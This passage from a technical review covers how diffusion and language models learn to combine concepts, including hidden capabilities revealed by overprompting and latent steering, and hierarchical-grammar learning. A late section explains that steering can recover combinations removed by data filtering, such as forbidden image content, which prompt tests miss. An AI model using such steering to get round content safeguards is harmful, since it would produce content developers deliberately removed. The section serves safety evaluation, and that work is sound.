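Gradient descent shrinks the error along axis $k$ in proportion to $e^{-a_k t}$, so progress from a start near zero follows $1-e^{-a_k t}$. This is the toy model's $1-(1-p)^t$ with a separate rate $a_k$ for each concept. Learning is faster for concepts that change the images strongly or that come with varied examples. On this account, colour appears late in the cube because learning along its axis is slow.

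In deeper networks, the output for the test point first moved towards the right answer, then turned back towards the training cloud with the strongest signal, and later approached the answer again. This can't happen in the toy model. Yang and colleagues predicted a similar detour for diffusion models and found it when they trained one, as its accuracy on unseen combinations didn't rise steadily. So a developer who sees a combination fade during training can't assume that the model has lost it permanently.

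A network may also have to learn skills one at a time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino effect", in which a network starts to learn one skill just after it finishes another. This can happen because some tasks are more common than others or because one skill builds on another. In the toy model with $p = 0.05$, eight abilities take about 53 steps on average when learned side by side, but 160 when learned one after another. The time to learn all $n$ abilities then grows in proportion to $n$, and the expected explosion of capabilities is much slower.

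It is a simplification to say that a model "learns" an ability at one moment, because it can succeed occasionally before it succeeds reliably. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a language model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. With further training by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers), the model soon produced most of the solution patterns for five numbers at least once, but it took considerably longer to produce the right pattern reliably. For removing a combination, the first occasional successes are what matter, because someone who wants the forbidden picture can generate many images until one shows it.

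### Other explanations for sudden composition

Several abilities may appear together because they all depend on something the network has just learned. Lubana and colleagues define emergence as a sudden improvement on several tasks at once, just after the network learns a structure that those tasks share. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language with a grammar and with rules about which properties go with which things. The networks started to improve on narrower tasks once they had learned the grammar and these rules. By this definition, the cube is a doubtful case, because its blue classes didn't improve together.

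Lubana and colleagues compare the process to percolation, where adding links to a network one at a time suddenly joins small clusters into a large one. Percolation has a true transition at a critical point, which the toy model lacks. They used the comparison to predict how the onset of the abilities would shift when they changed the structure of the data.

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) gives a particularly clear example of a missing piece. Linear networks learned facts of the form "$a$ stands in relation $x$ to $b$" by giving each entity a position and each relation a displacement. In these artificial worlds, a step $z$ always equals a step $x$ followed by a step $y$, but this rule isn't built into the networks. Rydel trained some of them on facts about $z$ that involved different entities from the facts about $x$ and $y$, so they could fit every training fact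 without learning that $z$ equals $x$ followed by $y$.

Adding one fact removed the ambiguity. After 2,000 more epochs, networks with two or three layers answered all the withheld questions about $z$ correctly, while identical networks that continued training without the extra fact answered about 3% correctly. Longer training is always enough eventually in the toy model, but not in Rydel's experiment, because the original facts don't determine the answer. The networks are linear and the worlds contain no images, so the experiment is best taken as proof that longer training on the same data can be insufficient.

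Rydel also measured how far apart in time different compositions can emerge within one network when the data do determine them. Over 16 such rules, the median time to emerge ranged from 4,000 to about 21,400 epochs in single-layer networks, but only from 1,125 to 1,400 in three-layer ones. The theory predicted these times almost exactly from the training facts and the starting weights. An ability that looks sudden can be predictable to someone who has the training data and knows the learning rule.

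For language models, the best-known theory of combined skills is about scale instead of training time. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal estimate that if a model handles individual skills reasonably well, scaling it up tenfold gives similar performance on pairs of skills, and scaling it up another tenfold does the same for groups of four. Groups of eight would then need a thousandfold increase. In the toy model, going from one ability to eight doesn't even double the training time. Scale and training steps are different quantities, but the two theories clearly differ on whether large combinations require far more of them than single skills do.

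*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) notes that skill groups grow slowly in size, with no abrupt transition. In its own theory, however, the ability to combine most pairs of skills appears abruptly around a certain amount of training compute. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that diffusion models gradually learn deeper rules of an artificial grammar as the number of training samples grows.

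### Does the product rule hold?

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the conditions for the rule. A model that solves two problems with probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$ solves both in one run with probability $a_1a_2$ if each problem is as easy inside the combined task as it is alone and success on one is independent of success on the other. The cube model did not meet the first condition at epoch 20, when it could make large triangles blue but not small ones.

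The rule also needs care when a model gets several attempts. If each of two parts succeeds with probability 0.5, a model given two attempts has a 0.4375 chance of getting both parts right in the same attempt. Testing each part separately with two attempts and multiplying the results gives 0.5625. This is too high because it includes cases where the parts succeed only in different attempts, such as when the child is right in one image and the glass of wine is right in the other.

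*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested the product rule directly in language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers kept each model frozen and trained a small block of input vectors for each skill, which was an operation on strings of digits, such as shifting the digits to the left or swapping neighbouring pairs. They then placed two blocks in front of a string to prompt the model to apply both operations in order. If skills $A$ and $B$ work alone with accuracies $P_A$ and $P_B$, the rule predicts an accuracy of $P_A P_B$ for the pair.

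All 27 pairs fell significantly below this prediction on all four models. Average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4%, compared with 88% to 100% when the model applied the operations in two separate calls. In one variant on the smallest model, every skill scored 100% alone, so the predicted accuracy for every pair was also 100%, but the median pair reached 0.3%.

The same skills usually did work with operations that had been present during their training, with a median accuracy of 100%. In another experiment on two of the models, skills trained alongside particular partner blocks reached medians of 98.0% and 95.3% with those blocks. Replacing the partners with separately trained blocks for the same operations cut the medians to 12.7% and 0.5%, although each replacement worked at least 90% of the time on its own. The skills had apparently learned to work with specific partner blocks.

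These skills were trained separately on frozen models, and each pair had to run in sequence. The cube model learned its concepts together in one network, which is much more favourable, so the near-total failure is little evidence of how often image models fail. But it shows that a model can learn every part of a combination and still be unable to combine them. The toy model excludes this possibility because it counts a combination as learned as soon as the last part is learned.

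*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) provides similar evidence for diffusion models. In its experiments, accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more combinations were withheld from training. The mistakes were often near misses, such as red or blue instead of purple, or one object too many. The models had therefore at least partly learned the concepts, but an all-or-nothing score would give these images no credit. The paper also argues that earlier experiments with single objects, including the cube, were unusually easy because sizes and colours varied continuously, so the training images densely covered the possible combinations.

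## Abilities that exist before prompts can bring them out

If a half-trained model draws a red triangle when asked for a blue one, it may be unable to make triangles blue, or it may be able to but respond badly to the prompt. The picture looks the same in both cases, so Park and colleagues tried to distinguish them by altering the model's input and internal values at many points during training. With these changes, the model produced a combination absent from its training data well before it did so from ordinary prompts. The researchers call this a hidden capability and compare it to the second language of a bilingual person who normally speaks only their first.

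### Concept space and concept signal

Park and colleagues assume that some process $G$ turns a list of concept values $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$ into an image, and that the values vary independently. The concept space is the set of all such lists, with one axis per concept. If the concepts are colour and size, the four classes of circle (large red, large blue, small red and small blue) are the corners of a square. A model's output for a request is a point in this square, with the probes' average probabilities as its coordinates. During training, the point traces a path, which shows what the model draws instead of the requested picture.

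Concept signal measures how strongly the image changes when one concept changes:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

The training loss adds up errors over all pixels, so mistakes in a concept with a strong signal increase it more, and training tends to correct them sooner. Park and colleagues set the strength of the colour signal by changing the contrast between red and blue. In a strong-signal dataset, the average red was (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the average blue (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), as amounts of red, green and blue light. In a weak-signal dataset, the averages were (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), both greyish. They reduced the variation of colours within each class in proportion, so that the model couldn't reach the other colour only by extending the variation it had seen.

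A concept's signal also depends on the other concepts. In a follow-up with circles that were 70% or 30% of the image width, recolouring a small circle changes only about 18% as many pixels as recolouring a large one. Nobody knows $G$ for photographs, so people have to judge the signal for themselves.

### Copying a familiar class, then turning

The main experiment used only circles. Park and colleagues made 2,048 images per class, each 32 by 32 pixels with a circle in a random position. They trained the model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested it on small blue ones, a class at concept distance 1. The conditioning input was one number for size and three for colour. Each run of 20,000 weight updates, or steps, took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

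The experimenters measured how fast the model learned a concept by the number of steps it needed to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen class. The model learned colour faster when the colour contrast was greater, and size faster when the size difference was larger. This is better evidence than the late appearance of blue in the cube experiment, because the experimenters changed the signal and measured the resulting change in speed.

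The relative strength of the signals also determined which mistakes the model made. A request for a small blue circle first produced small red circles when size had the stronger signal, and large blue ones when colour did. These two training classes are equally far from the target, so concept distance can't predict which one the model will copy. In this phase, which Park and colleagues call concept memorization, the model gets the concept with the stronger signal right and takes the other value from a familiar class.

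Later the path turned sharply towards the correct corner. If one signal was much stronger than the other, the model's outputs resembled the training class more closely and the path turned later. An experiment with a third concept, background colour, showed similar turns, but in one version two of the three tested classes were still wrong after 80,000 steps.

Park and colleagues reproduced the shape of these paths with a formula. They let the output move towards a target $d(t)$ that itself shifts over time:

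$$d(t) = \tilde z + (\hat z - \tilde z)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-\hat t)}}$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the training class that the model copies at first, $\hat z$ is the correct answer, and $\hat t$ is the time of the switch. The simulated paths look much like the real ones, but the switch is built into the formula, so the formula only describes the turn in the paths and doesn't explain why it happens.

### The structured identity mapping task

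Yang and colleagues tried to explain how ordinary training produces the turn, using the clouds of points described earlier. If a perfect generator draws a picture from a list of concept values, and perfect probes then classify the picture, the result is the original list. For their structured identity mapping task, Yang and colleagues therefore left out the pictures and trained a network to return the point it receives.

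In this task, the distance $\mu_k$ of a cloud is the concept signal, its spread $\sigma_k$ is the diversity of the examples, and the test point is $(\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_s)$. The learning rate $a_k = \sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2/s$ is the average squared coordinate along axis $k$. One cloud in $s$ contributes $\mu_k^2$, and all of them contribute the variance $\sigma_k^2$. Errors along an axis with large coordinates add more to the loss, so training removes them faster.

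If two clouds have a spread of 0.05 and lie at distances 1 and 2, the model learns them at rates of about 0.5 and 2, so doubling the signal makes learning about four times as fast. Yang and colleagues could also reverse the order in which concepts were learned by giving the concept with the weaker signal more varied examples.

A network with one layer learns each axis independently and never takes a detour. Yang and colleagues therefore analysed a two-layer network, which computes $UU^\top x$ from the input $x$. In the matrix $W = UU^\top$, the entry $w_{ij}$ sets how much input coordinate $j$ contributes to output coordinate $i$. A network that has learned the task has $w_{11} = w_{22} = 1$ and $w_{21} = w_{12} = 0$. Let concept 1 have the stronger signal. For two concepts, and without a small extra term in the first line, their equations become:

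$$\frac{dw_{kk}}{dt} = 2a_k\,w_{kk}(1-w_{kk}), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

$$\frac{dw_{21}}{dt} = w_{21}\left[(a_1+a_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}w_{11}(3a_1+a_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}w_{22}(3a_2+a_1)\right]$$

At the test point, the output for the weaker concept is $w_{21}\mu_1 + w_{22}\mu_2$. The test error can then fall, rise and fall again:

1. All entries start close to zero. The entry $w_{11}$ grows fastest, at rate $2a_1$, followed by $w_{21}$ at rate $a_1+a_2$ and $w_{22}$ at rate $2a_2$.
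2. If $w_{21}$ happens to be positive, part of the strong concept leaks into the output for the weak one. This moves the output in the right direction, and the test error falls, although the network has hardly learned the weak concept.
3. When $w_{11}$ is near 1 and $w_{22}$ is still near 0, the bracket in the second equation equals $(a_2-a_1)/2$, which is negative. The leak shrinks, the output drops back towards the training cloud of the strong concept, and the error rises.
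4. Finally $w_{22}$ grows towards 1, and the error falls for good.

The training loss falls throughout, so a developer who watches only the loss would see none of this. Yang and colleagues call the early progress an "illusion of generalizing". It depends on chance, because $w_{21}$ is as likely to start negative as positive. The detour was strongest when the points had few dimensions.

The equation for $w_{kk}$ also gives an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to the tiny starting value, then speeds up, and slows again near 1. The model can therefore learn a single concept late and quickly, even when no accuracies are multiplied together.

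Longer training doesn't always help. If $w_{21}$ starts too large or the two signals are too similar, $w_{21}$ can push $w_{22}$ to zero before $w_{22}$ has grown. In one run with three concepts, the network combined two of them and never added the third.

The detour Yang and colleagues found in diffusion models has the same shape. The path for small blue circles bent towards the class favoured by the stronger signal before it reached the right corner. This agreement with the theory is only qualitative. A linear network that copies points is a very rough stand-in for an image generator, and the theory doesn't predict at which step a real model will turn.

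### Getting the picture without an ordinary prompt

Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already set colour and size separately when its path turned, and only needed more training to respond correctly to ordinary requests. To test this, they took checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) from five runs with a weak colour signal and tried to get small blue circles from each one in three ways.

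The ordinary request used the usual values for blue, such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). "Overprompting" exaggerated the colour. Park and colleagues tried five values, from the ordinary one up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and kept the best score.

The other method changed the vector $h$ that the network computes from the conditioning:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

To get $h_{\text{blue}}$, they fed a very blue colour value into the embedding module, the part of the network that computes $h$, and took the component of $h$ along the resulting direction. They built $h_{\text{large}}$ in the same way from a large size value. The formula strengthens "blue" and weakens "large". They tried four values each for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for a total of 16 settings.

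Both interventions produced small blue circles from about step 6,000 in all five runs, at about the same point as the turn in concept space. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy at about step 8,000, while others never succeeded.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because overprompting had five attempts, one of which was the ordinary request, so it could hardly score worse than the ordinary request alone. But picking the best of five noisy scores can't turn consistent failure into consistent success, and the interventions didn't work on earlier checkpoints either.

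Classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the effect of the conditioning, gave a similar result. It helped with the unseen class only after the turn, and stronger guidance didn't remove the turn.

A further test replaced the embedding module of an earlier checkpoint with the one from the end of training. In some runs but not others, the modified checkpoint produced small blue circles around the time the other interventions started to work. The runs where this worked fit the idea that the rest of the network is ready before the embedding module is. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, suggested measuring how well the embedding separates the concepts as a sign of what a model can do.

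### Women with hats

On photographs, the gap was much longer. Park and colleagues trained a model on CelebA faces, using gender and hats as the two concepts and leaving women with hats out of the training data. After 2 million steps, requests for a woman with a hat still mostly produced women without hats. With the latent intervention, accuracy started to rise at around 500,000 steps. For the next 1.5 million steps, anyone testing the model with ordinary requests would have concluded that it couldn't draw women with hats.

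They also left out smiling women in a separate experiment with 30,000 images per class. The model again copied a training class first and then turned. According to the main text, it later generalized, but according to the appendix, it had not fully done so after 2 million steps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the turn than for eventual generalization.

### When captions leave out the colour

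So far, every training image came with complete information about its concepts. Web captions are less complete. A caption for a strawberry rarely mentions that it is red. Park and colleagues show an image generator that drew a red strawberry when the prompt asked for a yellow one.

The researchers reproduced this with coloured shapes. They trained the model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, with 1,000 images of each, and tested whether it could make a blue triangle. They masked the colour in a chosen share of the red triangles' labels. The more labels they masked, the longer the model took to learn to make blue triangles, and the triangles it made when asked for blue ones shifted from blue through purple to red. When every triangle label had its colour masked, the model came to treat "triangle" as meaning "red triangle".

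Their description of this effect uses an energy that training pushes down:

$$L(z_1,z_2) = \big((1-s\alpha)-z_1\big)^2 + (1-z_2)^2$$

Here $z_1$ is colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), $z_2$ is shape, $\alpha$ is the percentage of masked labels, and $s$ is a constant set to 0.01. The energy is lowest at $z_1 = 1 - 0.01\alpha$. When half the labels are masked, the minimum is at 0.5, a colour midway between red and blue.

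At that level of masking, ordinary requests failed in three of five runs even after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000. The formula suggests that the answer to an ordinary request may sit near the boundary between the two colours, so that small differences between runs determine which side it falls on. A stronger request for blue would then move the answer across the boundary in every run.

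### From steering to ability

Park and colleagues define a capability by what a model can produce, however it is prompted. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because someone could write a finished picture of a small blue circle into the network's last layer, and the network would output it even if it had learned nothing about circles. Whether steering reveals an ability therefore depends on what information the intervention adds.

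The main interventions give the network very little new information. They use "blue" and "large" directions built from the model's own responses to single concept values, and no pictures of small blue circles. Earlier checkpoints serve as a control, because an intervention that contained the picture should have worked on them too. The network therefore probably had most of what it needed to draw small blue circles by step 6,000.

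It is less clear that the ability was complete. The network might have responded to blue correctly but too weakly, and exaggerating the input could have made up the difference. Yang and colleagues' two-layer network shows that this could produce a gap of the observed size. Suppose $w_{22}$ starts at 0.001 and a probe switches from red to blue when the output is halfway between them. An ordinary request then succeeds when $w_{22}$ reaches 0.5. The most exaggerated blue lies about 2.75 times as far from red, so it succeeds at about 0.18, which the network reaches in 22% less time. The observed reduction, from 8,000 steps to 6,000, is 25%. This close match is weak evidence because the starting value is arbitrary, and starting at 0.01 would reduce the time by 33%. Still, an ability that grows smoothly from a small start can look like one that is complete but hidden.

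The guidance experiment counts against this reading, because if the response were merely weak, stronger guidance should have made the turn more gradual or earlier. A more direct test would report results for each strength of overprompting separately. Stronger overprompting should work earlier if the response grows gradually, but all sufficient strengths should start working at the same time if the ability appears all at once. The published curve shows only the best of the five values, so it doesn't show which of these happens.

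Replacing the embedding module is weaker evidence, because the new module comes from later in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a similar intervention in language models, where copying attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one brought out an ability early. The paper concludes that learning these patterns was the bottleneck, so the earlier model lacked an essential part. This kind of result can therefore show both that an ability was nearly present and which part was missing.

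Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits the effect of a small internal change in a language model into the three factors in its title. The effect depends partly on how well the chosen direction matches the concept, so an intervention that uses a poor direction can fail even when the model has the ability. Park and colleagues claim that no prompting method works before the turn, but their evidence covers only the methods they tried.

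### Later tests

No independent group seems to have repeated the checkpoint experiment. Yang and colleagues confirmed the turn in diffusion models, but several of them also wrote the original study, and they didn't test the interventions.

The closest independent work is by Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*. They trained small models on pictures of two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square", and compared prompting with steering in the trained models. To steer, they froze the network and added a vector to the prompt's encoding, fitting the vector so that the network got better at denoising pictures of the target. They also tried adding a vector in the middle of the U-Net.

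In one experiment, the shape at the back of the training pictures was blue if and only if it was a circle. After training, prompts couldn't separate the two properties, but steering produced blue shapes that weren't circles, and circles that weren't blue, with moderately high accuracy. In another, squares appeared at the back of training pictures but never in front. Prompts failed to put a square in front, while steering succeeded more than half the time. When only one combination was missing from otherwise balanced data, ordinary prompts worked best. In these experiments, steering therefore outperformed prompts only when the training data tied concepts together or left one out of a position.

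These results support the idea that prompting can underestimate a model's abilities, but they are weaker evidence for a hidden ability than the checkpoint test is. Because the prompt vector has 5,120 adjustable numbers and was fitted using pictures of the target, it may have supplied some of the missing information.

When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed a property from all training captions, however, neither prompts nor steering could control it well, even though the steering vector had been fitted to the right pictures. On faces, leaving either gender or hats out of the captions cut accuracy to about 50%, and leaving out both cut it to about 25%, which is what guessing would give. The results on shapes are more informative, because the vectors for faces had only 11 fitting steps, compared with 5,000 for shapes.

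This need not conflict with the success of overprompting on masked labels, because Park and colleagues masked only half of the labels in that test, so the model still had many examples of the word "red" paired with a red triangle. A model may need some labelled examples before it can treat a property as something separate that a prompt can change.

Steering gave mixed results in Stable Diffusion v1.5, where Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted each vector to 200 pictures. It clearly improved images of beakers. It often failed to make people walk left, and sometimes turned them to the right. The phrase "walking left" occurs in only 431 of the English captions in the model's main data source, while "walking" occurs in about 3.45 million. Steering for a black-and-white rainbow sometimes worked, sometimes removed the rainbow, and sometimes left it in colour.

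*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) also recovers unseen combinations from trained models. Its method searches the model's own denoising predictions for recurring patterns and guides sampling with a combination of them. The paper presents its results as support for the idea that trained models already encode unseen combinations, though it covers only combinations of familiar values.

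It is uncertain how far these results apply to large systems. Like the cube experiment, the main tests by Park and colleagues used single objects and continuous inputs. Overprompting needs continuous inputs because it pushes a value, such as a colour, beyond its usual range, and a word in a prompt has no obvious stronger version. Park and colleagues did get better combinations from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a simple form of overprompting, but they present this as a proof of concept.

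### Testing whether a combination is gone

The experiment with hats can also serve as a test of data filtering, because the training data contained women and hats but no women with hats. A developer who had removed pictures of women with hats on purpose, and then checked the model with prompts, would have gotten almost no such pictures for 2 million steps and concluded that the filtering had worked. Someone with access to the model's internal values could have produced them after about 500,000 steps.

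If a company wants to prevent a model from making pictures of children drinking wine, it doesn't matter much whether the ability was complete or only too weak to show. A slight response that a user can amplify is still a problem. A low success rate with prompts is therefore not a good measure of how much of the ability is left.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, cites evidence that fine-tuning can also hide abilities a model already had, and that simple changes to the model can reverse this.

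A better test would combine prompts with exaggerated conditioning, stronger guidance and steering along directions built from the separate concepts, such as "child" and "wine". These methods need no pictures of the forbidden combination, so success suggests that the model already has the ability to produce it. Vectors fitted to such pictures help estimate what a determined user could achieve, but they can't show by themselves that the ability survived. The developer should run the same fitting on a comparison model known to lack the ability, such as a very early checkpoint. If both models need the same fitting time and number of pictures, the combination probably comes mostly from the vector.

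The right test also depends on what kind of access users have. People who use a model through a website can usually change only the prompt and a few settings, so broad testing with prompts covers much of what they could do. Users of an open model such as Stable Diffusion can also change its internal values, so testing with prompts alone reveals little about what they could get from it.

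## Learning the rules of a hierarchical grammar

The cube experiment keeps the training set fixed and varies only the length of training. In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) ask how many different examples a diffusion model needs before it can assemble new ones correctly. Their data are hierarchical, like a portrait, in which edges form an eye, and eyes, nose and mouth form a face. The cube has no such levels, because shape, colour and size are separate properties of one object. A model of hierarchical data has to learn which parts go together at each level.

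### The random hierarchy model

The data come from the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial grammars that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced for classification tasks. Each data point starts as a single symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces this symbol with a short row of lower-level symbols, further rules replace each of those, and the bottom row is the finished string of tokens. Four numbers describe a grammar:

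- $v$, the number of different symbols at each level
- $s$, the number of lower-level symbols that replace one symbol
- $m$, the number of alternative replacements for each symbol, called synonyms
- $L$, the number of levels of rules

The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. Each symbol has $m$ equally likely replacements, called synonyms, and no two symbols share a replacement.

Here is a small grammar with $v=3$, $s=2$, $m=2$ and $L=2$:

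| Level-2 rules | Level-1 rules |
|---|---|
| P → AB or CC | A → xy or zx |
| Q → BC or AA | B → yz or xx |
| R → CB or BA | C → zy or yx |

To make a string, start with P, say, and choose AB. Then replace A with zx and B with yz, which gives zxyz. P has two replacements, and each of the two resulting symbols has two more, so P leads to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings. The three top symbols together give 24. In general, the number of strings is

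$$v \cdot m^{(s^L-1)/(s-1)}$$

where the exponent counts the replacements in one tree.

The number of strings grows much faster than the number of rules as a grammar gains levels, because each new level adds only $vm$ rules but multiplies the length of the strings by $s$. The example with 12 rules has only 24 strings. The grammar in the main experiment has $v=16$, $s=2$, $m=3$ and $L=5$, and its 240 rules generate $16 \times 3^{31}$, or about $10^{16}$, strings of 32 tokens.

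A string in the small grammar can also be valid locally but not as a whole. Of the 81 possible four-letter strings, 36 consist of two valid pairs, but only 24 of those also obey the level-2 rules. The string yzyz fails because it stands for BB, which no level-2 rule produces.

### Grouping features by context

The model sees only finished strings, so nothing tells it that xy and zx both stand for A. It can find out from what comes next. The table shows how often each letter follows the opening pair in the small grammar:

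| Opening pair | Hidden symbol | Next letter x | Next letter y | Next letter z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy or zx | A | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| yz or xx | B | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| zy or yx | C | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Synonyms have identical contexts, because the rest of the string depends only on the hidden symbol they share. A learner that groups pairs with similar contexts therefore recovers A, B and C. If it has seen xyyz but never zxyz, it can produce zxyz by replacing xy with its synonym zx.

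It can then rewrite each string using the hidden symbols, which halves the string's length, and repeat the procedure one level up. Favero and colleagues compare this to word2vec, which represents words based on the words that appear near them, except that here the grouping is repeated at every level.

Training a network to denoise favours learning the grammar's hidden symbols. Suppose noise has changed only the first token of a string, and the network has to guess the original from the other tokens. Swapping synonyms elsewhere in the string doesn't change the best guess, so the network needs only the hidden symbols of the neighbouring branches. In the 32-token grammar, this reduces the inputs from 31 tokens to 5 hidden symbols.

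### How many examples each level needs

With few examples, the model can't tell real differences between contexts from chance ones. The first level is an exception because a valid pair of tokens has no internal structure, so the model has to memorize it. There are $vm$ valid pairs at this level, so the model needs roughly $P_1 \sim vm$ examples.

For the higher levels, Favero and colleagues compare a signal with the noise in measuring it. To satisfy the rules at level $\ell$, the network must recognize the symbols one level below, and the correlation that reveals them has a typical size of

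$$C^{(\ell)} \simeq \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3 m^{\ell+2}}}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of all possible rows of $s$ symbols that the grammar uses. In a sample of $P$ strings, chance produces apparent correlations of about $1/\sqrt{v^2 m P}$. Setting the two equal and solving for $P$ gives

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{\ell+1}}{1-f}, \qquad \ell \geq 2$$

A larger vocabulary $v$ makes each symbol rarer, so more examples are needed. Each extra level multiplies the number of examples needed by $m$, because the choice among $m$ synonyms weakens the correlation. The factor $1/(1-f)$ grows without limit as $f$ approaches 1. As *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) explains, at $f=1$ every string of symbols is allowed, so the hierarchy imposes no constraint to detect.

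In the 32-token grammar, $f = 3/16$, and the formula gives these estimates:

| Level | Tokens under one symbol | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 |
| 2 | 4 | 532 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,595 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,785 |
| 5 | 32 | 14,356 |

A model could therefore learn the whole grammar from roughly one in 700 billion of its strings. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the derivation ignores constant factors and assumes that $v$ and $m$ are large. For the small grammar above, the formula gives 72 examples at level 2, which is three times the total number of strings.

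The number of examples a diffusion model needs grows moderately with string length. Doubling the length from 32 to 64 tokens adds one level to the hierarchy and triples the number of examples needed, while the number of possible strings rises from about $10^{16}$ to about $10^{31}$. Without assumptions about structure, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the size of the data.

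### The experiments on the grammar

Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net on 32-token strings, using a form of diffusion in which noise replaces tokens with other tokens at random. They varied the number of training strings from about a hundred to about a hundred thousand. Because the network was large enough to memorize its training set, they stopped each run when the error on held-out strings levelled off or began to rise. Then they generated 1,024 strings from each model and measured the share that obeyed the rules at each level.

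Models trained on few examples got only the low-level rules right, and the higher levels followed in order as the training set grew. Dividing the number of examples by $m^{\ell+1}$ roughly lined up the accuracy curves, as the formula predicts. The range of correlations between tokens also grew with the training set. In strings from models trained on little data, only nearby tokens were correlated, but with about 100,000 training strings, the correlations matched the theoretical curve at all distances.

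A second test varied the number of synonyms, $m$, in a grammar with two levels, 24 symbols and three tokens per rule. The number of examples needed for half the generated strings to obey the top-level rules grew roughly as $m^3$, again as predicted. A simple clustering algorithm that groups rows of symbols by their average context needed a similar number of examples. This is good evidence that the network uses the same statistical signal, although two methods can need the same amount of data and still work differently. For three levels, the published test of the $m^4$ prediction used only the clustering algorithm.

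The network's activations give more direct evidence. Favero and colleagues measured how much they changed when synonyms in a string were swapped but the higher-level symbols stayed fixed. The network began to satisfy the rules at a given level just when the deeper layers of its encoder stopped responding to synonym swaps one level below. So the network seems to have built representations of the hidden symbols.

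The task is easier because the layout of the tree is built into the U-Net. Each block merges exactly $s$ neighbours, the same number that a rule produces. Favero and colleagues expect other sufficiently deep networks to behave similarly. Depth matters, at least for classification, where Cagnetta and colleagues found that two-layer networks needed to train on a substantial fraction of all possible strings.

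The theory is also incomplete. Favero and colleagues assume that the network learns a rule as soon as the relevant correlation is detectable, and they prove this only for a linear model learning the first level in a single training step. Later proofs go further, but for other kinds of learning. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) shows that deep convolutional networks can learn such grammars layer by layer when each string is labeled with its top symbol, and *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) proves that level-by-level clustering recovers the hidden symbols.

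### Text and photographs

Favero and colleagues trained a text diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, to see whether the same stages appear with real data. After $10^8$ tokens, the model produced a jumble of words. After $10^9$, it produced phrases such as "But this way you became organic", which are fine locally but don't make sense as a whole. After $10^{10}$, whole sentences were more coherent, though the text still rambled.

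Two measurements support this impression. Up to about $7 \times 10^7$ training tokens, the generated tokens were no more correlated than chance. After that, the correlations extended over increasing distances. In the second measurement, the language model LLaMA-2-7B predicted each token of the generated text from the tokens before it. Additional context improved the predictions only up to a certain length, which grew as the model generating the text trained further.

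For images, they trained a U-Net with about 120 million parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with each photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. After 100 training steps the model produced textures, and after 1,000 it produced larger areas of colour and vague structures. At 10,000 steps, when the model had seen each photograph about once, its images had recognizable parts that didn't yet fit together. By 100,000 steps, most scenes were coherent.

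This is the reverse of the order in which a model generates a single image. A half-trained model also settles the layout early in generation, but it hasn't yet learned which layouts make sense.

To measure these stages, Favero and colleagues fed 10,000 generated images from each checkpoint into ResNet-18, a trained image classifier, and compared its internal values with those for real photographs. The values matched first in the early layers, which respond to local features, and then in successively deeper layers.

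The order by itself is fairly weak evidence for the theory, because the deeper layers of ResNet-18 compute their values from the earlier ones. Images with the wrong textures will therefore tend to produce wrong values in the deeper layers too. The grammar has a similar problem, because an invalid pair of tokens has no parent symbol, so there is nothing valid to check at the next level. The grammar results are convincing because the formula predicts the spacing between the levels. That prediction can't be tested on photographs, because nobody knows $v$, $m$ or $s$ for them.

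*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero's doctoral thesis, offers separate evidence that photographs have a hierarchy of parts. He and his colleagues added noise to ImageNet photographs and had a trained diffusion model restore them. As they increased the noise, larger and larger patches changed together. These linked changes peaked at about 60 to 70% of the full noising process, around where the main object turned into something else. Favero interprets this as a change in a high-level hidden symbol that alters all the parts below it.

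### Examples and training steps

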